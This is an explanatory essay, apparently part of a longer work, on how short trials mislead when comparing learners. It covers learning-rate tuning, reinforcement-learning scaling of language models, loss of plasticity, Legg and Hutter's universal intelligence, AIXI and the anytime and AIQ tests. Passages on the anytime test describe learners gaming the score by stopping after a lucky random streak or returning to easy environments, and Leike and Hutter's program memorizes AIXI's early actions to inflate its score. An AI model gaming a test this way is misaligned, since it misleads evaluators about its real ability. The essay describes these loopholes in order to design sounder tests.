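Training a real neural network involves both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, judging them after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. When they ran the schedules for 20,000 steps, the one chosen at 100 steps produced a training loss over a thousand times larger than the one chosen at 20,000. The difference in misread digits was less drastic, but the network tuned at 100 steps was still severely undertrained.

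They suggested removing the cause by averaging more data per step to reduce the noise, or by rescaling the parameters to even out the curvature. When they made a crude attempt at this by reusing the same small sample of data throughout each look-ahead, the tuner made the opposite error and chose learning rates so large that training became unstable.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

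More recent work on language models keeps the trials fairly short but uses them to estimate each method's ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on this (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor). Their models attempted mathematics problems and received a reward for each correct answer. Every 100 training steps, the team measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted this curve to the results:

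pass rate = R0 + (Rmax - R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^b).

Here C is the computation spent so far, R0 is the pass rate before training and Rmax is the highest pass rate the method can approach. Cmid is the computation needed for half of the eventual gain, and b determines how steep the rise is. The formula therefore has separate parameters for how high the pass rate will get and how quickly it gets there.

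Two of their comparisons resemble learners A and B. One varied how long the model's answers could be, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). The other varied the batch size, which is the number of answers the model learns from in one update:

| Setting | GPU-hours to half of the gain | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Answers up to 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 |
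| Batch size 512 | 2,818 | 0.605 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 0.645 |

After 2,500 GPU-hours, the fitted curve for short answers has reached about 49% of its eventual gain, and the curve for long answers only about 5%. For any starting pass rate between 0 and 0.5, the fitted curves cross between about 20,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues trained long enough to see the slower setting overtake the faster one in both comparisons.

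The final differences are small, however. Three runs of the same method gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so the team treats 0.02 as the margin of error for a ceiling. The gaps of 0.035 and 0.040 are only about twice that. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes longer answers and larger batches as slowing early progress and raising the ceiling, but it relies on the same experiments.

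The early leader often stayed ahead. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one method, then reversed those choices one at a time and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings all matched to within the margin of error, so the variants differed mainly in speed, and a tester who chose the early leader would have lost little. A much larger model they trained passed the small one's performance with a sixth of the computation and also had a higher ceiling, 0.710.

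The forecasts were accurate for methods that trained stably. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 16,000. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 100,000. For the larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 matched the results up to 45,000.

But these forecasts depended on using the right formula and leaving out the earliest training data. The team normally excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because some methods level off early or behave erratically in that period. They also tried a power law, the usual formula for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, the power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, but the real curve levelled off near 0.65.

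Some methods stopped following their fitted curves. The team's starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as the team had to cut off more and more answers that exceeded the length limit. The fitted formula does not account for such a breakdown. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the share of cut-off answers as a warning sign, since training usually became unstable when that share reached 10 to 15%.

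### Learners that stop learning

A learner can also do well at first and then get worse at learning. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. A network without plasticity can't learn new things well, even if no one tests it on the old ones.

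To measure it, they turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a series of 2,000 small tasks. In each task, the network had to learn to tell apart two of 1,000 categories, using 600 pictures of each. It went through these pictures 250 times, and then the researchers tested it on 200 new ones. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except for those leading to its two outputs, which the researchers reset for every task. They drew a new pair of categories at random each time, so later tasks were no harder on average than early ones.

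The network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. By then it did about as well as a linear network, which lacks the layered processing that gives deep networks their advantage. The result held for a wide range of network designs and settings, and one member of the team reproduced it independently.

The learning rate that looked best at the start was one of the worst later. Of the three that Dohare and colleagues report in detail, 0.01 gave the highest accuracy on the first two tasks, but its accuracy eventually fell below the linear network's. With the two smaller rates, accuracy rose at first and then declined, ending slightly above the linear network's. A tester who stopped during that rise would have seen a network getting better at learning.

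A test on a single task would miss loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found that Adam and dropout, two popular training techniques, made it significantly worse. They also describe earlier work by Ash and Adams, in which a network trained on part of a dataset before it received the rest ended up performing much worse than one that had all the data from the start.

Dohare and colleagues call their remedy continual backpropagation. Ordinary training gives a network small random weights at the start, then only adjusts them. Continual backpropagation also replaces a small fraction of the least useful units with new random ones after every example, so the network always has some units ready to learn. The researchers report that this appears to maintain plasticity indefinitely, though a finite experiment can't rule out a later decline. L2 regularization, an older technique that keeps weights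 small, also substantially reduced the loss of plasticity, particularly when they added small random changes to the weights.

### When early results predict later ones

Khatri and colleagues mostly compared variants of one training method, on the same model and the same problems. A single formula could describe all the stable variants, and most had nearly the same ceiling, so they differed mainly in how fast they improved. The learners in *LCDB 1.1* work in very different ways, and their learning curves have different shapes. An early lead among such learners is a weaker guide to later performance, unless the tester has already seen how each kind develops.

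Early rankings can be unreliable even when the methods being compared are similar. Early results were misleading for single settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Wu's short trials favoured small learning rates, which reduce noise, while Khatri's early results favoured small batches, which generally make updates noisier. A tester therefore can't correct for both with one rule about noise.

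Averaging over many tasks also makes a curve easier to predict. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, random variation in Khatri's pass rates is at most about 0.4 percentage points, compared with up to 12.5 points for a single problem with 16 attempts. Averages also smooth out sudden progress. Suppose a learner masters each of 1,000 problems suddenly, but at different times that follow B's learning curve. After 100 steps it will have mastered about 63% of them. Someone who knows the curve can predict that share from the beginning, but not which problems it will include. Each LCDB curve describes one dataset, so jumps like TabNet's remain visible.

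Averaging over many runs can't show a change that hasn't started yet. Dohare and colleagues averaged over 30 runs, and with the smaller learning rates the average still rose before it fell. A trial of 2 tasks would have led them to choose a learning rate of 0.01, but their experiment ran for 2,000 tasks. Khatri's successful forecasts covered runs only two or three times as long as the part used for fitting, and a one-second fitness test has to predict much further ahead than that.

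## How does universal intelligence try to avoid the short trial?

A tester who can't predict the rest of a performance curve could instead define a score that covers the whole curve. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines such a score for every learner across every environment. Legg and Hutter gathered definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and translated that phrase into mathematics. The result is a definition rather than a test, because no computer can calculate the score exactly.

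### Goals and rewards

The definition uses the same cycle of actions, observations and rewards as before, and the learner can be a program or a person pressing buttons. Legg and Hutter set goals through rewards because they can't assume that a learner understands language, much as people train dogs with food rather than explanations. The environment determines what earns a reward, so specifying the environment also specifies the goal. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but a good learner changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

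To turn a stream of rewards into one number, Legg and Hutter had to compare fast and slow starters. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, before it finds a way to earn 1.0. After 100 cycles, the first agent has earned about 90 and the explorer about 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads 936 to 900.

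Reinforcement learning usually weighs early against late rewards with a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. It multiplies the reward in cycle i by γ^i, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the factors. With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is 1/(1 - γ) = 20 cycles, and the first agent's value is 0.90 while the explorer's is 0.21. The explorer scores higher only if γ exceeds about 0.9983, a horizon of about 600 cycles, so choosing γ is much like choosing a trial length.

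Legg and Hutter rejected every fixed horizon because each is too short for some task. A horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also considered dividing the reward in cycle i by i², so that a learner plans further ahead as it gets older. This rule has no fixed horizon, but about 61% of its weight falls on the first cycle, and the explorer's value is again only 0.21.

Their solution was to drop the discount and put a condition on the environments instead. The total reward that an environment pays can never exceed 1, so the value of a learner in that environment is simply

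V = expected value of (r1 + r2 + r3 + ...) ≤ 1.

The coin game breaks this rule if it pays a dollar a round forever, but follows it if the payments shrink fast enough or stop. An environment may give all its reward in the first cycle, spread it out, or give none until cycle 1,000,000.

### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter wanted the range of environments to be as wide as possible, so they included every one that a computer can simulate and that obeys the limit on total reward. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter instead gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ - 20k³ + 70k² - 98k + 48 gives the same four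 numbers and then 58.

Universal intelligence measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine. This machine can be a programming language or a universal computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but most irregular strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves that environment's weight, and the weights of all environments add up to at most 1.

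The universal intelligence of a learner π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. For example, suppose the three simplest environments have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A fast, shallow learner does very well in the simplest one and badly in the others, and a slower, more general learner does fairly well in all three:

| Environment | Weight | Fast learner's value | Slower learner's value |
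|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5625 | 0.600 |

The slower learner narrowly wins on these three environments. But all other environments together can have a weight of up to 1/8, and the fast learner wins overall if its average value there is more than 0.3 higher than the slower learner's.

A specialist does much worse than either. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in other environments.

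### AIXI, the top scorer

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the prior probability 2^(-K). After every observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes this rule as a chain that alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over the possible responses, until the end of AIXI's lifetime.

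Suppose there were only two environments, X with weight 1/2 and Y with weight 1/4, and each gave a reward only for the first action. X gives 0.6 for going left, and Y gives 0.9 for going right. Going left has a weighted reward of 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.30, and going right has 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.225, so AIXI goes left. It then gets nothing in Y, where a learner that always goes right gets 0.9. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, no other agent has a higher weighted average reward than AIXI, even though AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

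AIXI will also accept a slow start. It performs an experiment that lowers its reward now if what it is likely to learn raises its expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. It should therefore be compared with a language model's design and training procedure, scored over the model's whole lifetime, rather than with a trained model.

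### Every environment has its own payday

Under universal intelligence, each environment determines when its own rewards arrive, and there is no common cut-off. A learner's late performance therefore counts in any environment that gives rewards late.

Suppose learners A and B practise in two environments that each give a single reward, equal to the learner's score at that step divided by 100. Early gives its reward at step 10, and Late gives its reward at step 1,000. A receives 0.38 in Early and 0.60 in Late, while B receives 0.09 and 0.90. If both environments have the same weight, B's total is slightly higher, at 0.986 against A's 0.979. A tester who stopped every trial at step 10 would never see the reward in Late.

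But the weights depend on how easily a program can specify when the reward arrives. If Late's shortest program is only one bit longer than Early's, its weight is half as large, and A leads by 0.68 to 0.54. Most large numbers take many bits to specify, so most environments with late rewards have little weight. However, a very short program can specify step 10^(10^10), which no physical trial will ever reach. Universal intelligence therefore gives more weight to an environment that gives its reward at this step than to one that gives it at a typical 100-digit step number.

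Rewards that shrink from the start can also favor foresight. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, a learner can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for none and get a much larger reward for sliding down in the next cycle. The rewards halve with every cycle, but climbing and then sliding still yields over five times as much as resting for both cycles. A learner that looks only one reward ahead will nearly always rest.

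### Time preference returns

Bounding the total reward brings back a preference for early rewards. This argument uses Legg and Hutter's definitions, but they did not make it themselves.

For any learner and any small amount, such as 0.01, there is a step T after which everything the learner earns, in all environments together, adds less than that amount to its score. The weights add up to at most 1, so some finite set of environments holds all but 0.005 of the total weight, as Hibbard (2008) pointed out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. The learner's expected total in each environment is at most 1, so in each environment in the set there is a step after which it has less than 0.005 still to come. T is the latest of these steps. After T, the environments in the set add less than 0.005 to the score, and all the others add at most 0.005.

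For any two learners with different scores, some finite trial ranks them correctly, and so does every longer one. A trial is long enough once the better learner's remaining rewards are worth less than the difference between the two scores.

However, the trial length T needed depends on the learner. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 the first time the learner presses a button. Learner P never presses it, while learner Q copies P for a million steps and then presses it. A shorter trial would end before Q gets any reward. Q could also wait longer than a million steps, so no single T works for every learner.

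Nobody can calculate T in general either. For any program p, there is an environment that runs p in the background, one step per cycle, and gives no reward until p halts. It then gives a reward of 1, and none after that. If p has n bits, the environment's code has n + c bits, where c is the same for every p, so the environment's weight is at least 2^(-(n+c)).

Suppose a rule could compute T for any learner and any small amount. We could then use it to find a T after which the learner's rewards add less than 2^(-(n+c)). If p halted after T, the reward from its environment would add at least that much, which is a contradiction. So if p is still running at step T, it will never halt. We could therefore use the rule to decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

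These environments give every learner the same amount of reward, so they don't affect the ranking. But if the reward also depends on what the learner is doing when p halts, these environments can distinguish between two learners that have received the same rewards until then.

With an explicit discount, T is easy to calculate, but late performance hardly matters. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a discounted version of the score. If two learners act alike for the first k steps, their scores can differ by at most the share of the discount weight that lies beyond step k. With γ = 0.95, learners that agree for 90 steps have scores within 0.01 of each other, and with weights of 1/i², 61 steps are enough. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could do well on such a test by memorizing AIXI's first k actions. With a large enough k, it could come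 as close to AIXI's score as its designer wished, even if it repeated one useless action forever afterwards.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a more recent generalization of AIXI, has the same property. It extends AIXI from rewards to other ways of valuing a history, but requires the valuation to be continuous. For endless histories built from a finite set of symbols, this means that for any chosen amount, there is a step, the same for every history, after which nothing can change the value by more than that amount. Genewein and colleagues accept that someone has to choose how to weigh near rewards against distant ones, and write that this trade-off has no unique best solution for tasks without a fixed end.

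Hibbard was unsure how to weight performance over time. An agent needs time to learn a new environment, so he considered counting only its later performance, or even only the limit of its performance. But he also regarded speed of learning as part of intelligence. He warned that if all environments weight time the same way, even the best agents will score almost nothing in very complex ones, because the heavily weighted steps will end before the agents have learned anything. Legg and Hutter's version avoids this because each environment has its own schedule.

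### Nobody can compute the score

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general. It is easy to find a program that prints a given string, but proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. However long we run them, some of these will still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually print the string.

Legg and Hutter answer that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although people can check for only a limited number of them. If passing those checks were the definition, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. A definition of intelligence as a fixed list of tasks would have a similar weakness.

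For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest drawing environment programs at random and averaging a learner's results. Researchers later tried this in the AIQ test and the anytime intelligence test. A tester could instead go through the programs from shortest to longest, but would have to reset the learner each time so that it couldn't learn the order.

Legg and Hutter also suggest replacing K with a measure that counts running time, since few people would call an environment simple if its short program took an enormous time to run. One candidate is Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps then has a complexity of about 120 instead of 100. Another is Schmidhuber's Speed prior, which assigns lower probability to objects that take longer to compute. Genewein and colleagues report that versions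 of AIXI based on a speed prior are computable but still impractical.

Penalizing time can also make late rewards count for very little, depending on how a tester applies the penalty. Suppose the tester divides each reward by the number of steps the environment has computed before giving it. All the rewards after step T then add at most 1/T to the score, so a trial of 100 steps misses at most 0.01 of any learner's score. This gives the tester a cut-off known in advance that works for every learner. But a reward at step 1,000 counts for only a hundredth as much as the same reward at step 10. Across the Early and Late environments, A's score would be about four times B's.

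Hibbard went further and proposed a finite model in which each environment has a limited number of states. The trial length may grow with that number, so learners can get more time where there is more to learn. This keeps part of Legg and Hutter's idea while giving the tester a definite time to stop. He also suggested writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with lower and upper limits on program length.

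### Thinking time is free

Universal intelligence counts cycles of interaction, not seconds of computation. The environment waits for each action, so a learner that computes for a year before every move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a millisecond. AIXI is an extreme case. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible responses per cycle, the next 20 cycles can go in about 10^32 different ways, and AIXI considers them for every computable environment.

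Some researchers think a definition of intelligence should include limits on resources. Hibbard was convinced by an argument for this from the AI researcher Pei Wang. Legg and Hutter consider the addition either unnecessary or wrong. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They would even consider a gigantic table of stored answers as intelligent as any other agent that performed equally well in as many environments. They value efficiency, but as a separate goal.

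Ignoring computation time is a reasonable way to define "intelligence", but it doesn't help a tester with a limited computing budget. If B needs ten times as long as A to compute each action, B still overtakes A at about step 110, but the tester has to wait ten times longer to see it. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks and scores an algorithm together with the hardware it runs on. The same program can therefore have different scores on different machines, which Legg and Hutter's definition rules out.

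### The choice of weights

Legg and Hutter leave open which reference machine to use, arguing that the choice has only a limited effect on K. One universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most the interpreter's length. But with a 100-bit interpreter, a weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

In the example of the two learners above, switching to a reference machine that needs one more bit for the second and third environments reverses the ranking. The weights of those environments fall to 1/8 and 1/16, and the fast learner wins by 0.506 to 0.475. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that such reversals can happen, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

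Hibbard proved that without some restriction on the machine, the score can depend almost entirely on one environment. He built a machine on which the program "1" produces a favoured environment, while any program for another environment must begin with more than n zeros. The favoured environment has weight 1/2, and all the others together have less than 2^(-n). With n = 10, every learner's score is within 0.001 of half its value in the favoured environment. If that environment is Early, universal intelligence depends almost entirely on a ten-step test, and A wins by about 0.19 to 0.04.

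Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen reference machine can also ruin AIXI. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and give a high prior probability to an environment that punishes departures from it. This environment behaves normally while the learner follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. An AIXI with this "dogmatic prior" follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and therefore never discovers that it could depart without being punished. Its score on an ordinary reference machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Conversely, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine that gives it nearly the highest score. Leike and Hutter conclude that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

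A bad reference machine does much less harm in pure prediction, where the learner sees the correct answer after every guess, so the machine's prior can cause only a limited number of extra errors. An agent that chooses actions sees only the results of the ones it takes, so it can hold a false belief about actions it hasn't tried forever. Leike and Hutter describe a dogmatic AIXI that is rewarded for predicting bits but gets only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half.

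Dropping the weights doesn't solve the problem. Leike and Hutter prove that no learner is then better than any other, if "better" means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any two learners, some environment rewards the first for acting as it does and punishes the second for acting differently. Equal weights can also fail. Hibbard gave equal weight to all finite environments of the same size that never return to the same state. He found that every learner then gets the same score, because across such a collection an environment's past behaviour carries no information about its future.

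Some preference is therefore necessary, but it need not be for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Hibbard had noted that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the programs here are questions, which get harder as the programs get longer. But if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights have to shrink towards zero as complexity grows. Legg and Hutter want learners to benefit on average from preferring simple explanations, even if this sometimes fails. In their example, a player has won $10 by saying "yes" in each round of a game, but in round 13 the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". Saying "yes" is still the intelligent choice then, given what the player knows.

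Researchers have also looked for an objectively natural reference machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another proposal requires short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and an accepted one. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this only moves the problem to the choice of the accepted machine. The requirement may also fail to exclude many bad machines. For a reward threshold of 0.001, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, but this is short for a simple policy such as "do nothing".

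*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes choosing a machine under which the score meets symmetry conditions. Leike and Hutter mention a symmetric choice that gives an agent acting at random a score of 1/2. This would fix the middle of the scale, but not how much weight to give an environment whose reward comes at step 1,000. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) discusses the same difficulty in a related measure by François Chollet, and suggests fixing a language with as little built-in information as possible. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) questions whether any such choice could make the score objective, because a program's performance always depends on the interpreter through which it acts.

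Other researchers have tried to fix AIXI instead of the score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while. An earlier design by Tor Lattimore, BayesExp, explores so much that its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero, whatever the reference machine, but this guarantee holds only in the limit. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions it knows will probably lose a lot of reward or be dangerous, and that a learner can meet the same standard by entering a trap where the best achievable reward is very low.

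Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it, so that the data determine what counts as simple. A prior learned this way would probably also reflect the timescales of the data. If most of the recorded tasks end within an hour, it would give little weight to environments whose rewards arrive after a year.

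## What happened when universal intelligence was turned into a test that runs?

Two groups of researchers designed runnable tests based on universal intelligence, and both had to decide how long a learner gets in each environment. In the anytime test, this time grows as the test goes on. In the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), the tester picks one trial length for all environments. In experiments with AIQ, one slow learner came first only when the trials were long.

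### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a test that an examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. They wanted it to work for any examinee, whether an ape or a program that acts within a microsecond.

The test grew out of the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published in 1998. In the C-test, people give the next letter in series such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer here is g, because two series alternate, one going back one letter at a time and the other going forward two. A computer generates the series and measures their complexity with Levin's Kt, and the C-test uses only series that have no rival explanation of similar complexity. People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a standard IQ test. But Sanghi and Dowe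 later showed that a relatively simple program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, which contain the same type of problem. The C-test also can't test exploration, because the examinee's answers don't affect how a series continues.

The anytime test uses environments that respond to the learner's actions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe didn't want to sample these environments using the weights from universal intelligence, because they estimated that the 16 or so simplest would have about 95% of the weight. Many simple environments are useless for a test because they give the same reward whatever the learner does.

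The anytime test also drops the rule that an environment can give a total reward of at most 1. Environments that obey this rule typically give most of their reward early, and the learner's average reward shrinks to zero as the trial gets longer. In the test, each reward instead lies between -1 and 1, and the environments are balanced, meaning that a learner acting at random averages zero in the long run. The tester can then compare average rewards from trials of different lengths.

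In some environments, one wrong move can leave the learner in a position where nothing it does makes any difference, so the tester learns nothing from the rest of the trial. A tester could avoid this by using only environments in which the learner can always recover from a bad decision. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe rejected that restriction because many real environments don't allow recovery, and learners that can always recover tend to be greedier and less reflective. They require instead that after any sequence of actions, the learner still has at least two ways to continue that lead to different total rewards within n steps. A mistake can therefore be permanent, but the learner's later actions still affect its rewards. Ordinary draughts breaks this rule because in some positions every move loses. Awarding more points for losing after 45 moves than after 25 would help to fix this.

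The same condition rules out most late rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recommend a small n, because with a large n an environment could satisfy the condition and still give no reward for thousands of steps. The environment Late from the previous section gives its only reward at step 1,000, so a test with n = 100 would exclude it.

### How the anytime test adapts

The test starts with the simplest environments and gives the learner almost no time in them, for example a microsecond. After each environment, it makes two changes:

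- It multiplies the time by 1.5.
- It changes the complexity in proportion to the learner's average reward. At complexity 10, an average reward of 0.4 raises the level to 12, and an average of -0.4 lowers it to 8.

No environment comes up twice, so a learner can't get a good score by remembering an earlier one. When the examiner stops the test, the score is the learner's average result across all the environments it has faced. The complexity level it reached isn't part of the score.

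To prevent cheating, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made each change in complexity proportional to the reward. If every bad result lowered the level by the same amount, a learner could do well in an easy environment, narrowly fail the next one, and keep returning to the easy ones. Under the proportional rule, it can return only by taking a large negative reward, which lowers its score.

They found another loophole in averaging rewards over a fixed time. A fast learner could act at random until its average happened to be good, then stop and keep that average until time ran out. To prevent this, they proposed ignoring more of the learner's latest rewards the longer it waits. If it takes ten actions in the first 2 seconds of a 10-second trial and then stops, only the first two rewards count.

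### Slow thinkers and slow learners

A learner can be slow because each action takes it a long time, or because it needs many actions to learn anything. The anytime test is not entirely fair in either case.

Suppose a person needs a second for each action. If the time starts at a microsecond, the first 35 environments end before the person can act, and each adds a zero to the average. These environments take only about three seconds altogether. But after 49 environments and 14 minutes, the person's score can't exceed 14/49, or 0.29, even with a perfect reward in every environment after the 35th. After 74 environments, which take about eight months, the limit is still only 0.53. A program that acts in well under a microsecond has no such limit.

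Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect slow examinees to get many zeros at first, and note that speed matters less when the examiner allows more time. They leave open how long a good assessment of a person or an ape would take. An examiner who knows roughly how fast the examinee is can start with a longer time. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had argued against configuring a test for each examinee in advance, because the results would not be comparable.

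They also describe a version that counts steps instead of seconds, so that thinking time doesn't affect the score. If an examiner runs both versions, a learner that does badly in the timed one but very well in the other is intelligent but slow. Alternatively, the examiner can use the history of rewards and times to calculate separate scores for potential intelligence and speed. Slow thinkers take much longer to test, which is also a drawback of universal intelligence.

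Counting steps does little for a learner like B, which acts as fast as A but needs more experience. Suppose both take the step-counting version, with trials of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 steps and so on, and learn from scratch in every environment. In a single environment, B's average score overtakes A's after about 257 steps. But the test also averages in all the short trials in which A did much better. After 23 environments and about 36,000 steps, the two are almost exactly level, and B leads from the 24th environment on. A search that stopped the test after 1,000 steps would therefore choose A. (This calculation ignores the changes in complexity, which would give A harder environments than B at first.)

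### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation, and adjusts its estimate after every step. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

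The examinee moves around a small network of cells with two other figures, Good and Evil. These two repeat the same fixed sequence of moves from different starting points. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. The examinee can see every cell and both figures, but has to work out which figure is which. For human participants, the researchers drew the figures as neutral symbols.

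Each person completed seven environments with 3 to 9 cells, each lasting 20 to 80 steps, for a total of 350 steps. Q-learning took the same 20 tests. The researchers kept the tests this short so that people could finish in about 20 minutes. They fixed the sizes and trial lengths in advance, so the experiment tested this type of environment but not the adaptive procedure.

Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and people earned 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test statistic that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of Q-learning. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed a more complex sequence, although the correlation was weaker for people (-0.26) than for Q-learning (-0.44). So the measure of complexity predicted difficulty to some extent, but the scores gave no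 sign that people are more intelligent than a simple algorithm.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They discuss several possible reasons for the result:

- **Preparation.** They chose Q-learning's two main settings from 400 combinations, after running each combination 1,000 times in random environments for 10,000 steps. The people had only the instructions.
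- **The environments.** Good and Evil repeat simple patterns and never react to the examinee. There is little chance to build on earlier knowledge or to use social skills, which is where people might do much better.
- **The amount of testing.** More environments, greater complexity and longer trials might change the result.

The researchers doubted that longer trials would favour people. People already found some of the patterns very difficult, and Q-learning needs many steps to converge, so extra time might help the algorithm more than it helped them. The researchers considered the choice of environments the more fundamental problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, also suspected that the simple random structure of such environments suits algorithms better than people. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it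 didn't vary the preparation, the type of environment or the trial length separately. It does show that a test can follow from a general theory and still fail to distinguish between examinees that most people would rank very differently.

### AIQ: random programs as environments

Legg and Veness built AIQ to stay closer to the original definition of universal intelligence. Instead of designing a class of environments, they draw random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands. Each command is a single symbol, and almost any string of symbols is a valid program, so BF programs are easy to generate at random. The test works as follows:

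1. Draw symbols at random until an end marker comes up. Any particular long program is less likely to come up than any particular short one, so the test doesn't need to weight the results by simplicity afterwards.
2. Decide at random whether to reverse the sign of all this program's rewards.
3. In each cycle, give the program the learner's latest action and its earlier ones, and run it. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from -100 to 100, and the next symbol becomes the learner's observation.
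4. Discard the program if it needs more than 1,000 computation steps in any cycle.
5. Run the learner in the environment for a fixed number of cycles, and average its results over many programs.

The limit in the fourth step removes programs that run too long or never finish. It applies to the environment's computation steps and is separate from the trial length, which is the number of cycles the learner gets. About 90% of the programs stayed within the limit, and a higher limit made no measurable difference to the results. Legg and Veness also added a command that writes a random symbol, so that environments could be unpredictable, and removed pointless code such as a plus followed by a minus.

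AIQ does not need to compute an environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The C-test needed a complexity value for each series, and for a program of 15 symbols this meant running over 2 trillion programs. AIQ draws programs at random, including longer programs that do the same thing as a short one, so all of these programs contribute to an environment's weight. The tester therefore knows the length of one program for each environment but not the environment's true complexity.

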